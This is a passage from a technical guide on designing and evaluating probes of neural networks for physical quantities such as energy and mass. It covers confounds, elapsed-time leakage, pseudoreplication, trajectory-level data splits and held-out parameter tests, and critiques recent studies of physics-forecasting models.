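- **Collisions.** A 1 kg ball moving at 1 metre per second hits a ball at rest, head-on and without losing energy. If the second ball also weighs 1 kg, the first stops dead. If it weighs 4 kg, the first bounces back at 0.6 metres per second and the second moves off at 0.4. The first ball must have the same mass in every run, because collisions reveal only ratios of masses.
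- **Known forces.** A push reveals the mass, as with the 900 kg car and its model. The size of the push must be the same in every run or part of the input.
- **A stated value.** The researcher gives the network the mass as an extra number.

Collisions have their own confounds. Before any training, people who judge the mass ratio of two colliding balls tend to use cues that don't determine it, and different people use different cues. A network might do the same. If the first ball always arrives at 1 metre per second, the network can infer the second ball's mass from its speed afterwards alone. Varying the arrival speed independently of the masses prevents this, because a 4 kg ball hit at 2.5 metres per second moves off as fast as a 1 kg ball hit at 1 metre per second.

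Stating the mass is the easiest option, but every layer can then copy it. If energy has twice the spread of peak speed, mass correlates with log energy at +0.71, so a probe for log energy scores an R² of 0.50 on a layer that only copies the mass.

The mass should also vary in the network's own training data. Gu and Yan trained a small model on a robot arm whose dynamics varied, and it learned to infer the dynamics from examples of the arm's motion and motor effort. When they trained it on a single version of the arm, it did not use those examples. A network trained with only one mass can likewise learn its task without inferring the mass, and then even a well-designed probing set can't recover it.

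### Changing the target instead of the data

Sometimes the researcher wants to keep the physical link between two quantities. *Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) simulated images of particles striking a block of lead. Each particle deposits its energy in a spreading pattern whose shape depends partly on that energy. A probe for shape could therefore score well by detecting energy instead.

Kakati left the images alone and redefined the target. Two parameters describe each shape, and the simulator draws their logarithms from distributions whose means and spreads depend on the particle's energy. For each parameter, Kakati subtracted the mean for that energy and divided by the spread:

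u = (log of the shape parameter − its mean at that energy) / its spread at that energy

The result measures how unusual a shape is for a particle of that energy. The two parameters also correlate with each other, so Kakati combined them into two new, uncorrelated coordinates. These coordinates recover the random numbers that the simulator originally drew, which don't depend on energy. A fit that predicted the first coordinate from energy alone scored zero or below.

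The same method works for springs. If a simulator gives stiffer springs smaller amplitudes, a researcher can probe for how far each amplitude departs from the typical amplitude at that stiffness. The method requires knowing the distribution the simulator draws from, so it is much harder to use with recorded data.

Probes had a higher median score on an untrained network than on any trained one, so ruling out energy as an explanation did not show that training had taught the networks about shape. Always guessing the median gave a median error of 0.665, and a probe's score was the amount by which it reduced that error. The untrained network's median score was 0.310, and a probe on the raw image scored 0.322.

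### Checks before training a probe

A researcher can check a design with nothing more than a table of each run's parameters. The correlation matrix of their logarithms comes first. For the spring it looks like this, with the mass fixed in all but the last row:

| How the researcher picks each run | E and A | E and k | k and A | E and vmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw k and A independently, equal spreads | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 |
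| Draw E and A, solve for k | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| Draw k and A with a correlation of −0.8, k with twice the spread | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Set k = 4/A⁴ | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Draw E, A and vmax, solve for k and m | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

The correlation matrix should cover only the runs that end up in the dataset. Suppose a researcher draws a pendulum's energy and length independently and then discards the runs that swing over the top. Short pendulums go over at lower energies, so the remaining high-energy runs have mostly long pendulums, and energy and length are correlated in the dataset.

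A low correlation can also hide a nonlinear relationship. If low-energy runs all have middling amplitudes and high-energy runs have either very small or very large ones, the correlation can be zero even though amplitude predicts energy well. The next check is to predict the target from each confound, using both a linear and a flexible model, and record the R². *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on pitfalls in brain decoding, recommends running exactly the analysis planned for the real data on the design variables. For a probe, that means using the same fitting method and the same training/test split, with the confounds in place of the activations. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* uses this approach to check whether balancing a sample has worked. Besides predicting drinking from brain scans, it predicts drinking from sex and from recruitment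 site, and predicts sex and site from the scans.

Confounds should be checked together as well as one at a time. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) arranged dot pictures so that no single visual property was informative about number, but people's estimates still shifted with the visual properties. In the spring design where stiffness and amplitude each explain 10% of the variance in log energy, checking them separately would not show that together they explain all of it.

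The variance inflation factor turns the joint R² into a cost:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from a linear fit of the target on all the listed confounds together. If a regression includes both the target and the confounds, their overlap multiplies the variance of the target's estimated coefficient by the VIF. An R² of 0 gives a VIF of 1, 0.50 gives 2, and 0.80 gives 5, so at 0.80 the researcher needs roughly five times as many runs as at 0 for the same precision. If the target is log energy and the list includes the logarithms of both stiffness and amplitude, the VIF is infinite however good the sampling, because log energy is a linear function of those two logarithms. The list should therefore contain only the confounds that the design is meant to separate from the target.

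How the researcher splits the data can undo a balanced design. For example, four runs might combine high or low energy with large or small amplitude, while the layer encodes only amplitude. If the researcher tests on the run with high energy and large amplitude, the only large-amplitude run left for training has low energy. The probe then learns that large amplitude means low energy and gets the test run wrong. The same thing happens whichever run the researcher leaves out, so the accuracy is 0% instead of the 50% expected by chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* traces systematic below-chance accuracies to this kind of mismatch. Holding out complete groups of four runs avoids it.

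Each dataset also has to be balanced separately. Woolgar, Golland and Bode discuss why brain decoding is so sensitive to confounds within individual participants. A difference in activation that has opposite directions in two people tends to cancel out in an ordinary average, but it raises the decoding score for both, because the score doesn't depend on the direction of the difference. Similarly, if a researcher probes many networks, each with its own twenty random runs, the chance correlations between two independent parameters average out to zero, but their squares average about 0.05.

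If a dataset fails these checks and the researcher can't simulate more runs, one option is to keep only a subset in which the target and the confound are uncorrelated. *Confounds in neuroimaging* illustrates the drawback with matching men and women on strength, which discards most of the strongest and weakest people and so narrows the range of the training data. For springs, suppose log stiffness and log amplitude are independent and normally distributed with equal spreads. Thinning the runs to another normal distribution, in which energy and amplitude are uncorrelated, keeps at most about 24% of them. Even when that many are kept, the spreads of log amplitude and log energy both shrink to about a third of their original values. If every run uses the same spring, no such subset exists.

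## Elapsed time and repeated frames

A table of each run's parameters shows only how runs differ, but researchers usually train a probe on all of the many time steps within each run. Elapsed time becomes a confound in runs with friction, while in runs without it, thousands of time steps repeat a handful of energies. Either problem can inflate a probe's score, no matter how carefully the researcher chose the parameters.

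### How well a clock predicts energy

With weak friction proportional to speed, a mass on a spring loses about the same fraction of its energy in every cycle. Ignoring a small ripple within each cycle,

log E = log E₀ − 2γt

where E₀ is the starting energy, t is the elapsed time and γ is the damping rate, the rate at which the amplitude shrinks. The 2 appears because energy depends on the square of amplitude.

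Suppose γ is 0.1 in every run, each run lasts 20 time units, and the researcher samples times evenly. The term 2γt then ranges from 0 to 4, so energy falls about 55-fold. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its range squared divided by 12, so time contributes 16/12 = 1.33 to the variance of log E. If log E₀ has a spread of 0.5, the starting energies contribute 0.25. A probe that can read only a clock therefore scores

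R² = 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.25) = 0.84

Longer runs make this worse, and at 40 time units the clock scores 0.96. Varying the starting energy more widely helps, but the score falls slowly. Lowering it to 0.50 in the 20-unit runs requires a spread of 1.15 in log E₀, so the starting energies must cover a roughly 100-fold range (two spreads either way) instead of a 7-fold one.

### How a network keeps time

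Transformers normally receive a code for each step's position in the sequence. If every sequence begins when its run begins, position is elapsed time.

A transformer can encode elapsed time even without position codes. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models without these codes, then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict which of 1,024 positions an activation came from. On the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as on a model with learned position codes. They suggested that the network counts the earlier steps available to it, because each step can draw on earlier steps but not later ones. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) constructs weights that do this in a single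 layer. The first step carries a marker of 1 and all others carry 0, so averaging the marker over steps 1 to t gives 1/t.

Even an untrained transformer's activations can carry information about elapsed time. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, compared activations at different positions in networks with random weights. Of two earlier positions, the nearer had the more similar activation about half the time before the first attention layer and 97% to 99% of the time after it. Energy in a damped system falls over time, so a probe for energy could do well on both a trained network and its untrained baseline by reading elapsed time.

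Many recent language models use rotary position codes, which are designed to convey only the distance between two positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that absolute position still affected attention in all three model families they tested, mostly within the first 25 tokens. With one token per time step, those 25 tokens cover more than a third of a 65-step trajectory.

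Recurrent networks, which update a running state at every step, can also track elapsed time. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one to judge which of three stimuli lasted longest. During the delays between stimuli, 21% of its units peaked at particular moments and another 62% rose or fell steadily. An orderly sequence of peaks was present before training when the starting weights were structured, but didn't appear even after training when they were random. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) found that recurrent networks trained on timing tasks track elapsed time by moving through a stereotyped sequence of states.

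Both studies of recurrent networks rewarded the networks for keeping time, so a network trained to forecast springs may encode elapsed time more weakly. The researcher can check this by probing for elapsed time directly.

### Separating energy from time

One remedy is to start the network's input at a random point in the run. Suppose each simulation lasts 25 time units and the network gets a 5-unit window that starts anywhere between 0 and 20. Position in the window now contributes 0.08 of the total variance of 1.67 in log E, so a clock that counts steps scores 0.05 instead of 0.84. For a spring with this kind of friction, a late window looks exactly like an early window from a run that started with less energy, so the network can't infer how old the run is. It may be able to in other systems. For example, a decaying fluid tends to get smoother, so a network could estimate a frame's age from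 its appearance.

Testing at a single time step prevents the probe from using elapsed time to predict log E, because time no longer varies. It also makes a high R² harder to reach. If the probe's mean squared error is 0.1 in both cases, its R² is 0.94 over all time steps but 0.60 at a single step, where the variance of log E is only 0.25. A drop of this size therefore doesn't show that the probe was relying on time. If every run has the same damping, log E at any one step is log E₀ minus a constant, so a layer that stored only the starting energy would still pass the test perfectly.

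Varying the damping between runs fixes that problem but only weakens the confound with elapsed time. If γ ranges evenly from 0 to 0.2, with the same average as before, elapsed time still explains 40% of the variance in log E. Friction always removes energy, so later steps have less on average whatever the range of γ. The damping rate also becomes a confound, and in this example it explains another 40% by itself.

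In runs without damping, a predictor that uses only elapsed time scores zero. But such runs may be absent from the training data of a network trained on damped motion, and some simulators can't sustain them for long. Modgil stopped the frictionless fluid runs at 24 frames instead of 64 because swirling motion otherwise built up at the smallest scales the simulation could represent.

Another option is to keep the friction and add energy with a periodic force, so that the spring settles into oscillations of constant amplitude. The researcher should discard the start of the run, before the initial transient has faded. When γ is 0.1, the transient takes about 30 time units to fall to 5% of its initial amplitude. After that, energy doesn't decline with time, but it does depend on the strength of the force and how closely its frequency matches the spring's, so both need to vary. Random kicks are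 probably better for probing, since they make energy rise and fall at unpredictable times within a run.

If the runs already exist, the researcher can subtract the part of the target that time predicts before scoring, as Modgil did for the decaying fluid. In the first example, subtracting the average decline from log E leaves the deviation of log E₀ from its mean. A clock can't predict this, so its score falls from 0.84 to 0. But a layer that encodes log E perfectly and has no clock scores only 0.16 on the new target, because most of the variation in log E comes from time and the probe cannot remove it. The researcher can avoid this by also subtracting the average decline from the activations, or by training the probe on ordinary log E and subtracting the decline from both its predictions and the true values. The energy layer then scores 1 and the clock still scores 0.

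Unless the decline is linear, the subtraction should use the average at each time step in the training runs rather than a straight line. If damping varies between runs, the average decline doesn't match most of them either, and a layer that encodes both time and damping can still predict part of what remains after the subtraction.

### Why a separate probe for each time step changes the question

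Fitting a separate probe at each step holds time fixed within each fit, but time still affects the score if the researcher pools the predictions from all steps into one R². Each probe has its own weights and constant, and in the damped example the constants alone can reproduce the average decline. The pooled R² is therefore 0.84 even when every weight is zero.

Scoring each step separately avoids this, but the probe's weights can still supply some of the physics. Suppose that every spring has the same stiffness and mass, and that every run starts from rest at full stretch. Without friction, the position at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the amplitude and ω sets the frequency. Suppose also that a layer encodes only the current position. A single probe for amplitude across all steps scores about zero over whole cycles, because a large swing produces large positive and large negative positions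 equally often. A separate probe at each step can use the weight 1/cos(ωt), which converts position into amplitude exactly, except when the mass passes through its resting point. The researcher would then be crediting the network with a conversion that the probes' changing weights perform.

Separate probes for each time step test only whether some readout exists at each step, so testing the much stronger claim that one readout works throughout the run requires a single probe. For this reason, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) required one constant probe in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, although separate probes scored higher. To rule out a probe that only tracks elapsed time, a researcher can fit one probe to all time steps and then score it within each step.

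### Thousands of frames, twenty energies

Without friction, energy is constant within a trajectory, so 20 trajectories of 250 frames give 5,000 pairs of activations and energies but only 20 different energies. Mass and stiffness stay constant within a trajectory even with friction. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), for example, identical-looking objects differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness from one episode to the next, so each episode supplies one value of each. Matched sets can reduce the count further, since 25 trajectories in five equal-energy groups have only five different energies.

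Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when they measure many cells from each animal. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives the effective number of samples for n animals with m cells each:

effective samples = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between animals. With 10 animals, 20 cells from each and an ICC of 0.5, the 200 measurements count as about 19 independent ones. Without friction, energy is constant within a trajectory, so its ICC is 1, and 5,000 frames from 20 trajectories count as 20 independent measurements.

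The formula also applies to a probe's errors, which matters when the target changes during a run. If the probe overestimates energy at one step, it probably overestimates it at the next. With an ICC of 0.5 for the errors, the 5,000 frames provide about as much information as 40 independent samples.

Treating repeated measurements as independent can make weak evidence look very strong. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes a test of whether a population mean is 50, using ten measurements from each of two rats. Counting all 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, but counting only the two rats as independent gives 0.287, which is not statistically significant.

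Probing makes this worse because a layer offers so many numbers to correlate with the target. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, for instance, looked for the strongest correlations with energy among 5,120 activations, using 20 trajectories of 32 steps. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived how large the biggest of p chance correlations can get with n samples. When p is large, it is very unlikely to exceed

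√(1 − p^(−2/(n − 2)))

For 5,000 unrelated quantities and 20 energies, this is 0.78. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, the largest correlation is typically about 0.75, and about three correlations exceed 0.7. A researcher who counted all 640 time steps as independent would expect a maximum of about 0.15, and would treat a correlation of 0.7 as overwhelming evidence.

Real activations correlate with each other, so 5,000 of them give fewer than 5,000 independent chances of a high correlation with energy. But even with 500 independent activations, the highest chance correlation is typically 0.66. Activations also change during a run while energy doesn't, which lowers the correlation. If half of an activation's variance lies within runs, its correlation with energy over all frames is 0.71 times the correlation between its run averages and energy. This reduces a chance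 maximum of 0.75 to 0.53, which is still far above 0.15.

### Splitting by trajectory

A linear probe on 32 activations has 33 adjustable parameters, more than enough to match 20 arbitrary energies if each trajectory's activations stay close together. If the researcher splits frames randomly between the training and test sets, nearly every test frame has close neighbours in the training set from the same trajectory, with the same energy. The probe can then reach an R² close to 1 by identifying the trajectory, and it would do just as well if each trajectory's label were a random number. If the researcher holds out whole trajectories instead, random labels give an R² of around zero or below.

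*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured how much near-duplicates can contribute to precision when sensor recordings are cut into overlapping windows and split at random. Neighbouring windows that were 700 samples long and started one sample apart shared 99.86% of their data. Increasing the step between windows from 2 samples to 100, with all other settings matched, lowered precision under the random split by a median of 0.256.

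Training on the first part of each run and testing on the rest isn't enough to prevent leakage. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of splitting video frames for a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The network's image quality score was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Most of the advantage over new scenes remained with the split by time because characters, materials and lights persist throughout a scene. For a frictionless spring, all of the advantage could remain, because the energy is the same in every frame of a run.

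Any choice based on scores, such as which layer to report or how strongly to penalise large weights, needs the same kind of split. *PhyLatent* (2026), a study of networks that predict the effects of actions, kept episodes whole when splitting its probe data and repeated the split three times. Repeating the split is sensible when there are few runs, since a 20% test set from 20 runs contains only four energies.

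### Shuffling by trajectory

To estimate the score expected by chance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the labels, refit the probe and score it again. Shuffling individual frames gives a misleading estimate because it destroys the slow changes that can produce a high score by chance. Neuroscientists know this problem well. In 2021, according to The Transmitter, Guido Meijer reported as satire that 70% of the neurons in mouse recordings correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Neural activity and prices both drift slowly, but a standard test assumes that successive measurements are independent.

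The remedy is to reassign whole recordings. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* tests whether neural activity predicts behaviour from the same session better than behaviour from another session, using 1,000 random reassignments. For a probe, the researcher replaces each trajectory's energies with the complete series from another trajectory of the same length. A simulator also makes it easy to generate new series, much as *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* does with simulated sessions.

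*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that what a shuffle test rules out depends on what the shuffle preserves. In the damped example, shuffling frames gives a chance score near zero, so a clock's score of 0.84 looks far above chance. Exchanging whole energy series preserves the decline in each one, so the clock scores about 0.84 on the shuffled labels too, and a probe has to beat that score. Similarly, if energy is constant within each run, the numbers in a random-number baseline must be as well.

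Exchanging trajectories doesn't help with confounds such as amplitude, which vary with energy from run to run. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* likewise recommends permutation for slowly changing variables, but warns that identifying which variable a neuron represents is harder. The number of trajectories also limits the test. Five trajectories have only 120 possible orderings, so the p-value can't go below 1/120.

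### Uncertainty over trajectories

Error bars should also be computed by resampling whole trajectories. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws test trajectories at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes R², and repeats this about a thousand times. The interval to report is the middle 95% of the results. If the training set is small, the researcher should also resample it and refit the probe each time, making sure that no trajectory appears in both the training and test sets. Modgil resampled trajectories but notes that the resulting intervals leave out the variation between networks trained from different random starting weights. Measuring that variation requires training several networks.

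Counting frames as independent can make a confidence interval far too narrow. Suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies in 20 test trajectories. For roughly normal data, the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.96. Counting 5,000 frames as independent would shrink it to between 0.89 and 0.91. Recording more frames from the same runs won't narrow the correct interval much. A researcher who can simulate 5,000 frames should therefore usually simulate 500 short runs instead of 20 long ones, provided that each is long enough for the network to compute the energy.

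## Testing probes on held-out parameter ranges

Splitting by trajectory keeps the training and test runs apart, but both usually still come from the same ranges of stiffness and amplitude, so a confound that predicts energy in one set predicts it just as well in the other. A held-out sweep is a harder test because the researcher tests the probe on a range or combination of parameters that was excluded from its training. Success on a sweep can be evidence that the probe reads the right quantity, as researchers often assume, but this depends on what they hold out. Some sweeps make a confounded probe look better.

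### Which held-out runs expose a confound

Take a probe for log energy that in fact reads only amplitude. Its training springs have stiffnesses from 1 to 16 N/m and amplitudes from 0.5 to 2 metres, independent of each other and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The two contribute equally to the variance of log energy, so the probe scores 0.50 on new runs from the same ranges. There are four main ways to hold runs out:

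- Leave a gap inside the training range, for example stiffnesses from 3 to 5.3. With a fluid, the gap might be a band of Reynolds numbers, which compare a flow's inertia with its viscosity.
- Test on values beyond the training range, such as stiffnesses from 16 to 256.
- Test on new combinations of familiar values. The probe might train on soft springs with small amplitudes and stiff springs with large ones, then face soft springs with large amplitudes and stiff springs with small ones. In video, familiar objects in new scenes are a similar test.
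- Change the correlation between energy and amplitude while keeping the average and spread of each the same.

The table gives the scores of the amplitude-reading probe. A probe that reads energy scores 1 throughout.

| What the researcher holds out | R² on runs like the training runs | R² on the held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in stiffness (3 to 5.3) | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Gap in amplitude (0.87 to 1.15) | 0.56 | 0.04 |
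| Higher stiffness (16 to 256) | 0.50 | −5.5 |
| Larger amplitude (2 to 8) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New combinations, divided at 4 N/m and 1 metre | 0.88 | −4.4 |
| Changed correlation (from 1 to 0) | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The gap in stiffness is the most misleading test. A probe that ignores stiffness in effect uses the average value, 4, which lies inside the gap. Its score therefore rises from 0.44 to 0.96, and a researcher would probably report that it generalizes to unseen springs. A gap in amplitude reveals that the probe ignores stiffness, because the runs inside the gap have nearly equal amplitudes, as in a matched set.

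The choice of parameter matters just as much when testing beyond the training range. Higher stiffness changes the relationship between energy and amplitude, so a probe that reads only amplitude fails badly. Larger amplitude doesn't change that relationship, so the same probe does as well as before. The results are reversed for a probe that reads only stiffness, so a sweep over one parameter can rule out only one of the confounds. The new combinations expose both confounds, and the two probes score the same on them. None of these tests exposes a probe that reads log stiffness and log amplitude separately and adds them, because that sum gives the correct log energy everywhere.

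The fall from 1 to −1 in the last row is the one seen earlier for a probe trained at a single stiffness, and a short calculation extends it to any correlation. In training, log E = 2 log A + c, and the probe uses this formula. In the test set, log energy has the same variance V as before, and so does 2 log A, but their correlation is now r. The mean squared error is V + V − 2rV, which gives

R² = 1 − (2V − 2rV) / V = 2r − 1

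The probe scores 1 when r is 1, 0 when r is 0.5, and −1 when energy and amplitude are independent. A probe that reads energy scores 1 at any r.

A held-out test can also miss a confound if it is scored by correlation. Many papers report the correlation between predicted and true values instead of R², and correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or scale factor. If the probe is trained on springs with a stiffness of 4 and tested only on springs with a stiffness of 16, it underestimates every energy by a factor of four, but its predictions still correlate perfectly with the true energies.

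### When a probe fails on unfamiliar runs

A low score on held-out runs doesn't necessarily mean the probe used a confound, because the new springs may also be unlike those in the network's training data.

To help distinguish a confound from the effect of unfamiliar input, researchers can report the network's prediction error on the held-out trajectories alongside its error on familiar ones. If the forecasts stay accurate while the probe fails, unfamiliar input is a poor explanation and a confound becomes more likely. If both fail, researchers can't tell which explanation is right. If the probe succeeds where the forecasts fail, the probed quantity may be easy to compute from the input.

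In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of a pendulum that was always 1 metre long. Each network had to forecast the next 400 steps from two images. One version decoded the pendulum's angle and velocity from the images, then predicted its motion with a learned equation. Its typical error in the angle was 0.22 radians.

They then made the pendulum 1.5 metres long. When the images still showed a 1-metre rod, the error rose to 0.99 radians. Two images reveal the angle and the velocity but not this hidden length, so no network could have forecast the motion correctly. When the images showed the longer rod, the error was almost as large, at 0.94. The length was now visible, but training on a single length does not require a network to use it. If an energy probe failed on either set, that would not be evidence about what the network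 encodes at 1 metre.

A second version, without the equation of motion, had an error of 0.88 radians at the original length and 0.90 radians at the longer, held-out length. Its forecasts were already poor at the original length, so the small increase in error doesn't show that it predicted well at the new one. Researchers therefore need to report the error itself as well as the increase.

More frames can make a hidden-length test fair because the motion gradually reveals the ratio of gravity to length. Christou and colleagues recovered this ratio to within 0.03% from the true angles and velocities for 32 frames by adjusting one number in the learned equation. When they used angles and velocities decoded from images, the average error was 24%, so the ratio may be hard to extract even when the information is present in principle.

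A probe can fail at a held-out parameter value even when the network's forecasts remain accurate. Doubling the pendulum's mass left the forecast error at exactly 0.22 radians, because mass doesn't affect the swing, but it doubled the energy. A probe trained at the original mass to predict energy in joules would therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

To catch such cases, the researcher can check whether the input determines the target. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* compares two estimates of each physical parameter, one directly from the observations and one from a linear probe on the activations. If neither is accurate, the problem probably lies in the input. If only the direct estimate is accurate, the network may have discarded the parameter or encoded it in a form a linear probe can't read.

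### Internal energy in simulated gas and stars

Internò and colleagues ran one of the largest held-out tests of physics probes so far. They used three simulations: a two-dimensional layer of turbulent gas that cools by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. For each, they trained four kinds of network to predict the next frame and reported the networks' own errors. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for the total internal energy, which is the gas's heat energy, without the energy of its overall motion. Each probe applied the same weights at every grid point and summed the results.

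Internò and colleagues trained the probes only on familiar settings and tested them on 39 others: nine cooling rates, three phases of the star's evolution, and 27 supernova environments with different gas densities and shares of heavy elements. The table shows the best probe for each simulation, except in the supernova row, which gives the forecasting errors of all four networks.

| Simulation | Held-out settings | Network's forecasting error | Correlation of probe with energy | Probe's average percentage error |
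|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 9 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 37% |
| Red supergiant | 3 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 18% |
| Supernova | 27 | 0.30 to 0.40 | about 0.2 | 140% |

They conclude that a linear probe can find the energy when the network forecasts well. This pattern holds across the three simulations but not among the red supergiant networks, so good forecasts are evidently not enough to make energy linearly readable. A standard U-Net, a common image-processing network, had a forecasting error of 0.09, and its probe was off by 26% on average. A Fourier neural operator, which processes spatial frequencies, had a lower forecasting error of 0.05, but its probe was off by 95%.

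Their theoretical argument has a related weakness. They derive an upper limit on the error of the best linear probe:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small term for the time step

Here ε is the network's forecasting error, K measures how far the target departs from a linear function of the physical state x, Var(x) is the variance of x, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Under the same assumptions, the limit holds for any smooth quantity, including confounds, so it gives no reason to think that a probe reads energy rather than something that varies with it.

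In these simulations, the obvious candidate for a confound is pressure, which every network received as an input. In the turbulent layer, internal energy per unit volume is exactly 1.5 times the pressure, whatever the cooling rate, so the new settings can't separate the two. Similarly, new amplitudes can't separate energy from squared amplitude when every spring has the same stiffness. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that matched the probe's output and found 1.48 times the pressure. They present this as a recovered physical law, but a probe would give the same result if the network just passed along its pressure input.

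The paper compares the probe with a linear fit to the raw input, which had a correlation of only 0.32 in the turbulent layer. This comparison is unfair because the probe shared its weights across the grid, while the raw fit used a separate weight for each of four fields at each of 128 × 128 grid points. That meant fitting 65,536 weights to nine training runs. With the same sharing, the raw fit would need only four weights. Setting the pressure weight to 1.5 and the others to zero would give the current frame's energy exactly and closely approximate the next frame's. This fit would almost certainly beat the network's correlation of 0.83.

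In the red supergiant, pressure and density together determine the internal energy, and the relationship is the same in every phase. The search found a formula of 1.45 times the pressure plus 0.42 times the density times the square of the radial velocity. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a valid correction for the energy of convection, partly because its units are right. The units are weak evidence, though, because their search penalized formulas with inconsistent units. Internal energy also excludes the energy of motion, and the term is close to the kinetic energy of the radial motion (half the density times the squared velocity), so the probe may well have mixed in a confound. The result rests on only three test runs.

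New cooling rates change how fast energy falls with time, so they could expose a probe that reads elapsed time instead of energy. Correlation is a poor way to detect such a probe, because in a single run whose energy decays exponentially to a fifth of its starting value, time and energy have a correlation of −0.98 at any cooling rate. The average percentage error is more useful, and at 37% it is fairly large. Internò and colleagues don't list the nine cooling rates, so it is unclear whether those rates fall inside or outside the training range.

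The supernova result is harder to interpret because the networks also forecast poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training all of it further to predict the energy. This reduced the average error from 140% to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. They reasonably attribute the improvement to new learning, since the frozen network had shown little sign of encoding the energy. In the turbulent layer, fine-tuning made little difference, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.83 for the probe on the frozen network.

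### The dispute over planetary orbits

Researchers disagree about whether a network that predicts orbits has learned gravity, and the disagreement centres on fine-tuning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of gravitational forces, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should predict the remaining forces correctly.

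Given the forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated pairs of a star and a planet, then searched for formulas that matched its predictions. Five samples of test systems gave five different formulas, all wrong; one was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses. They then gave the same labels to a nearest-neighbour method, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered the correct law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

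That check used information the network lacked, since the network received only positions. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, and the masses varied up to 10,000-fold. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two labelled points from each test system, which could indicate the scale of the force. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion determines both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, so missing information about mass probably doesn't explain the failure.

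Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment but froze the network and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 held-out sets of orbits, they obtained these average scores:

| Method | Correlation with force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

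They argue that the network had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed it. Fine-tuning drastically changed the activations in the deeper layers. Among the units it changed most, the strongest correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. They attribute the loss to the fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass had a single value, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. They say the network could therefore discard the quantities that vary and rely on constant ones.

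This explanation has several problems. A star mass that never varies can't help a network predict a force that does, so it is unclear why fine-tuning would preserve mass and discard distance. The criticism also applies to only part of the original study. The eight planets share one star, but the 9,000 simulated systems, which produced the strange formulas, had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Internò and colleagues cite one of these formulas as an example of the damage. They also list a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues chose, and larger steps tend to disrupt a network more. They show that fine-tuning can ruin a probe's ability to read a quantity, but it is less certain that this happened in the original experiment.

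Vafa and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that ordinary probes can't answer their question, because such probes don't show which of several decodable quantities the network uses. A frozen probe's correlation of 0.91 is compatible with that view. Liao and Cao report that such a gap between what can be decoded and what the network uses predicts failure on unfamiliar data. The two groups are therefore partly measuring different things, so both could be right.

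Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer another explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the network learn a separate list of numbers for each bin. In the released network, a linear fit from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents position this poorly can't compute distances, let alone forces. This seems too strong. The same network predicts positions almost perfectly, so its later layers may well represent them more accurately.

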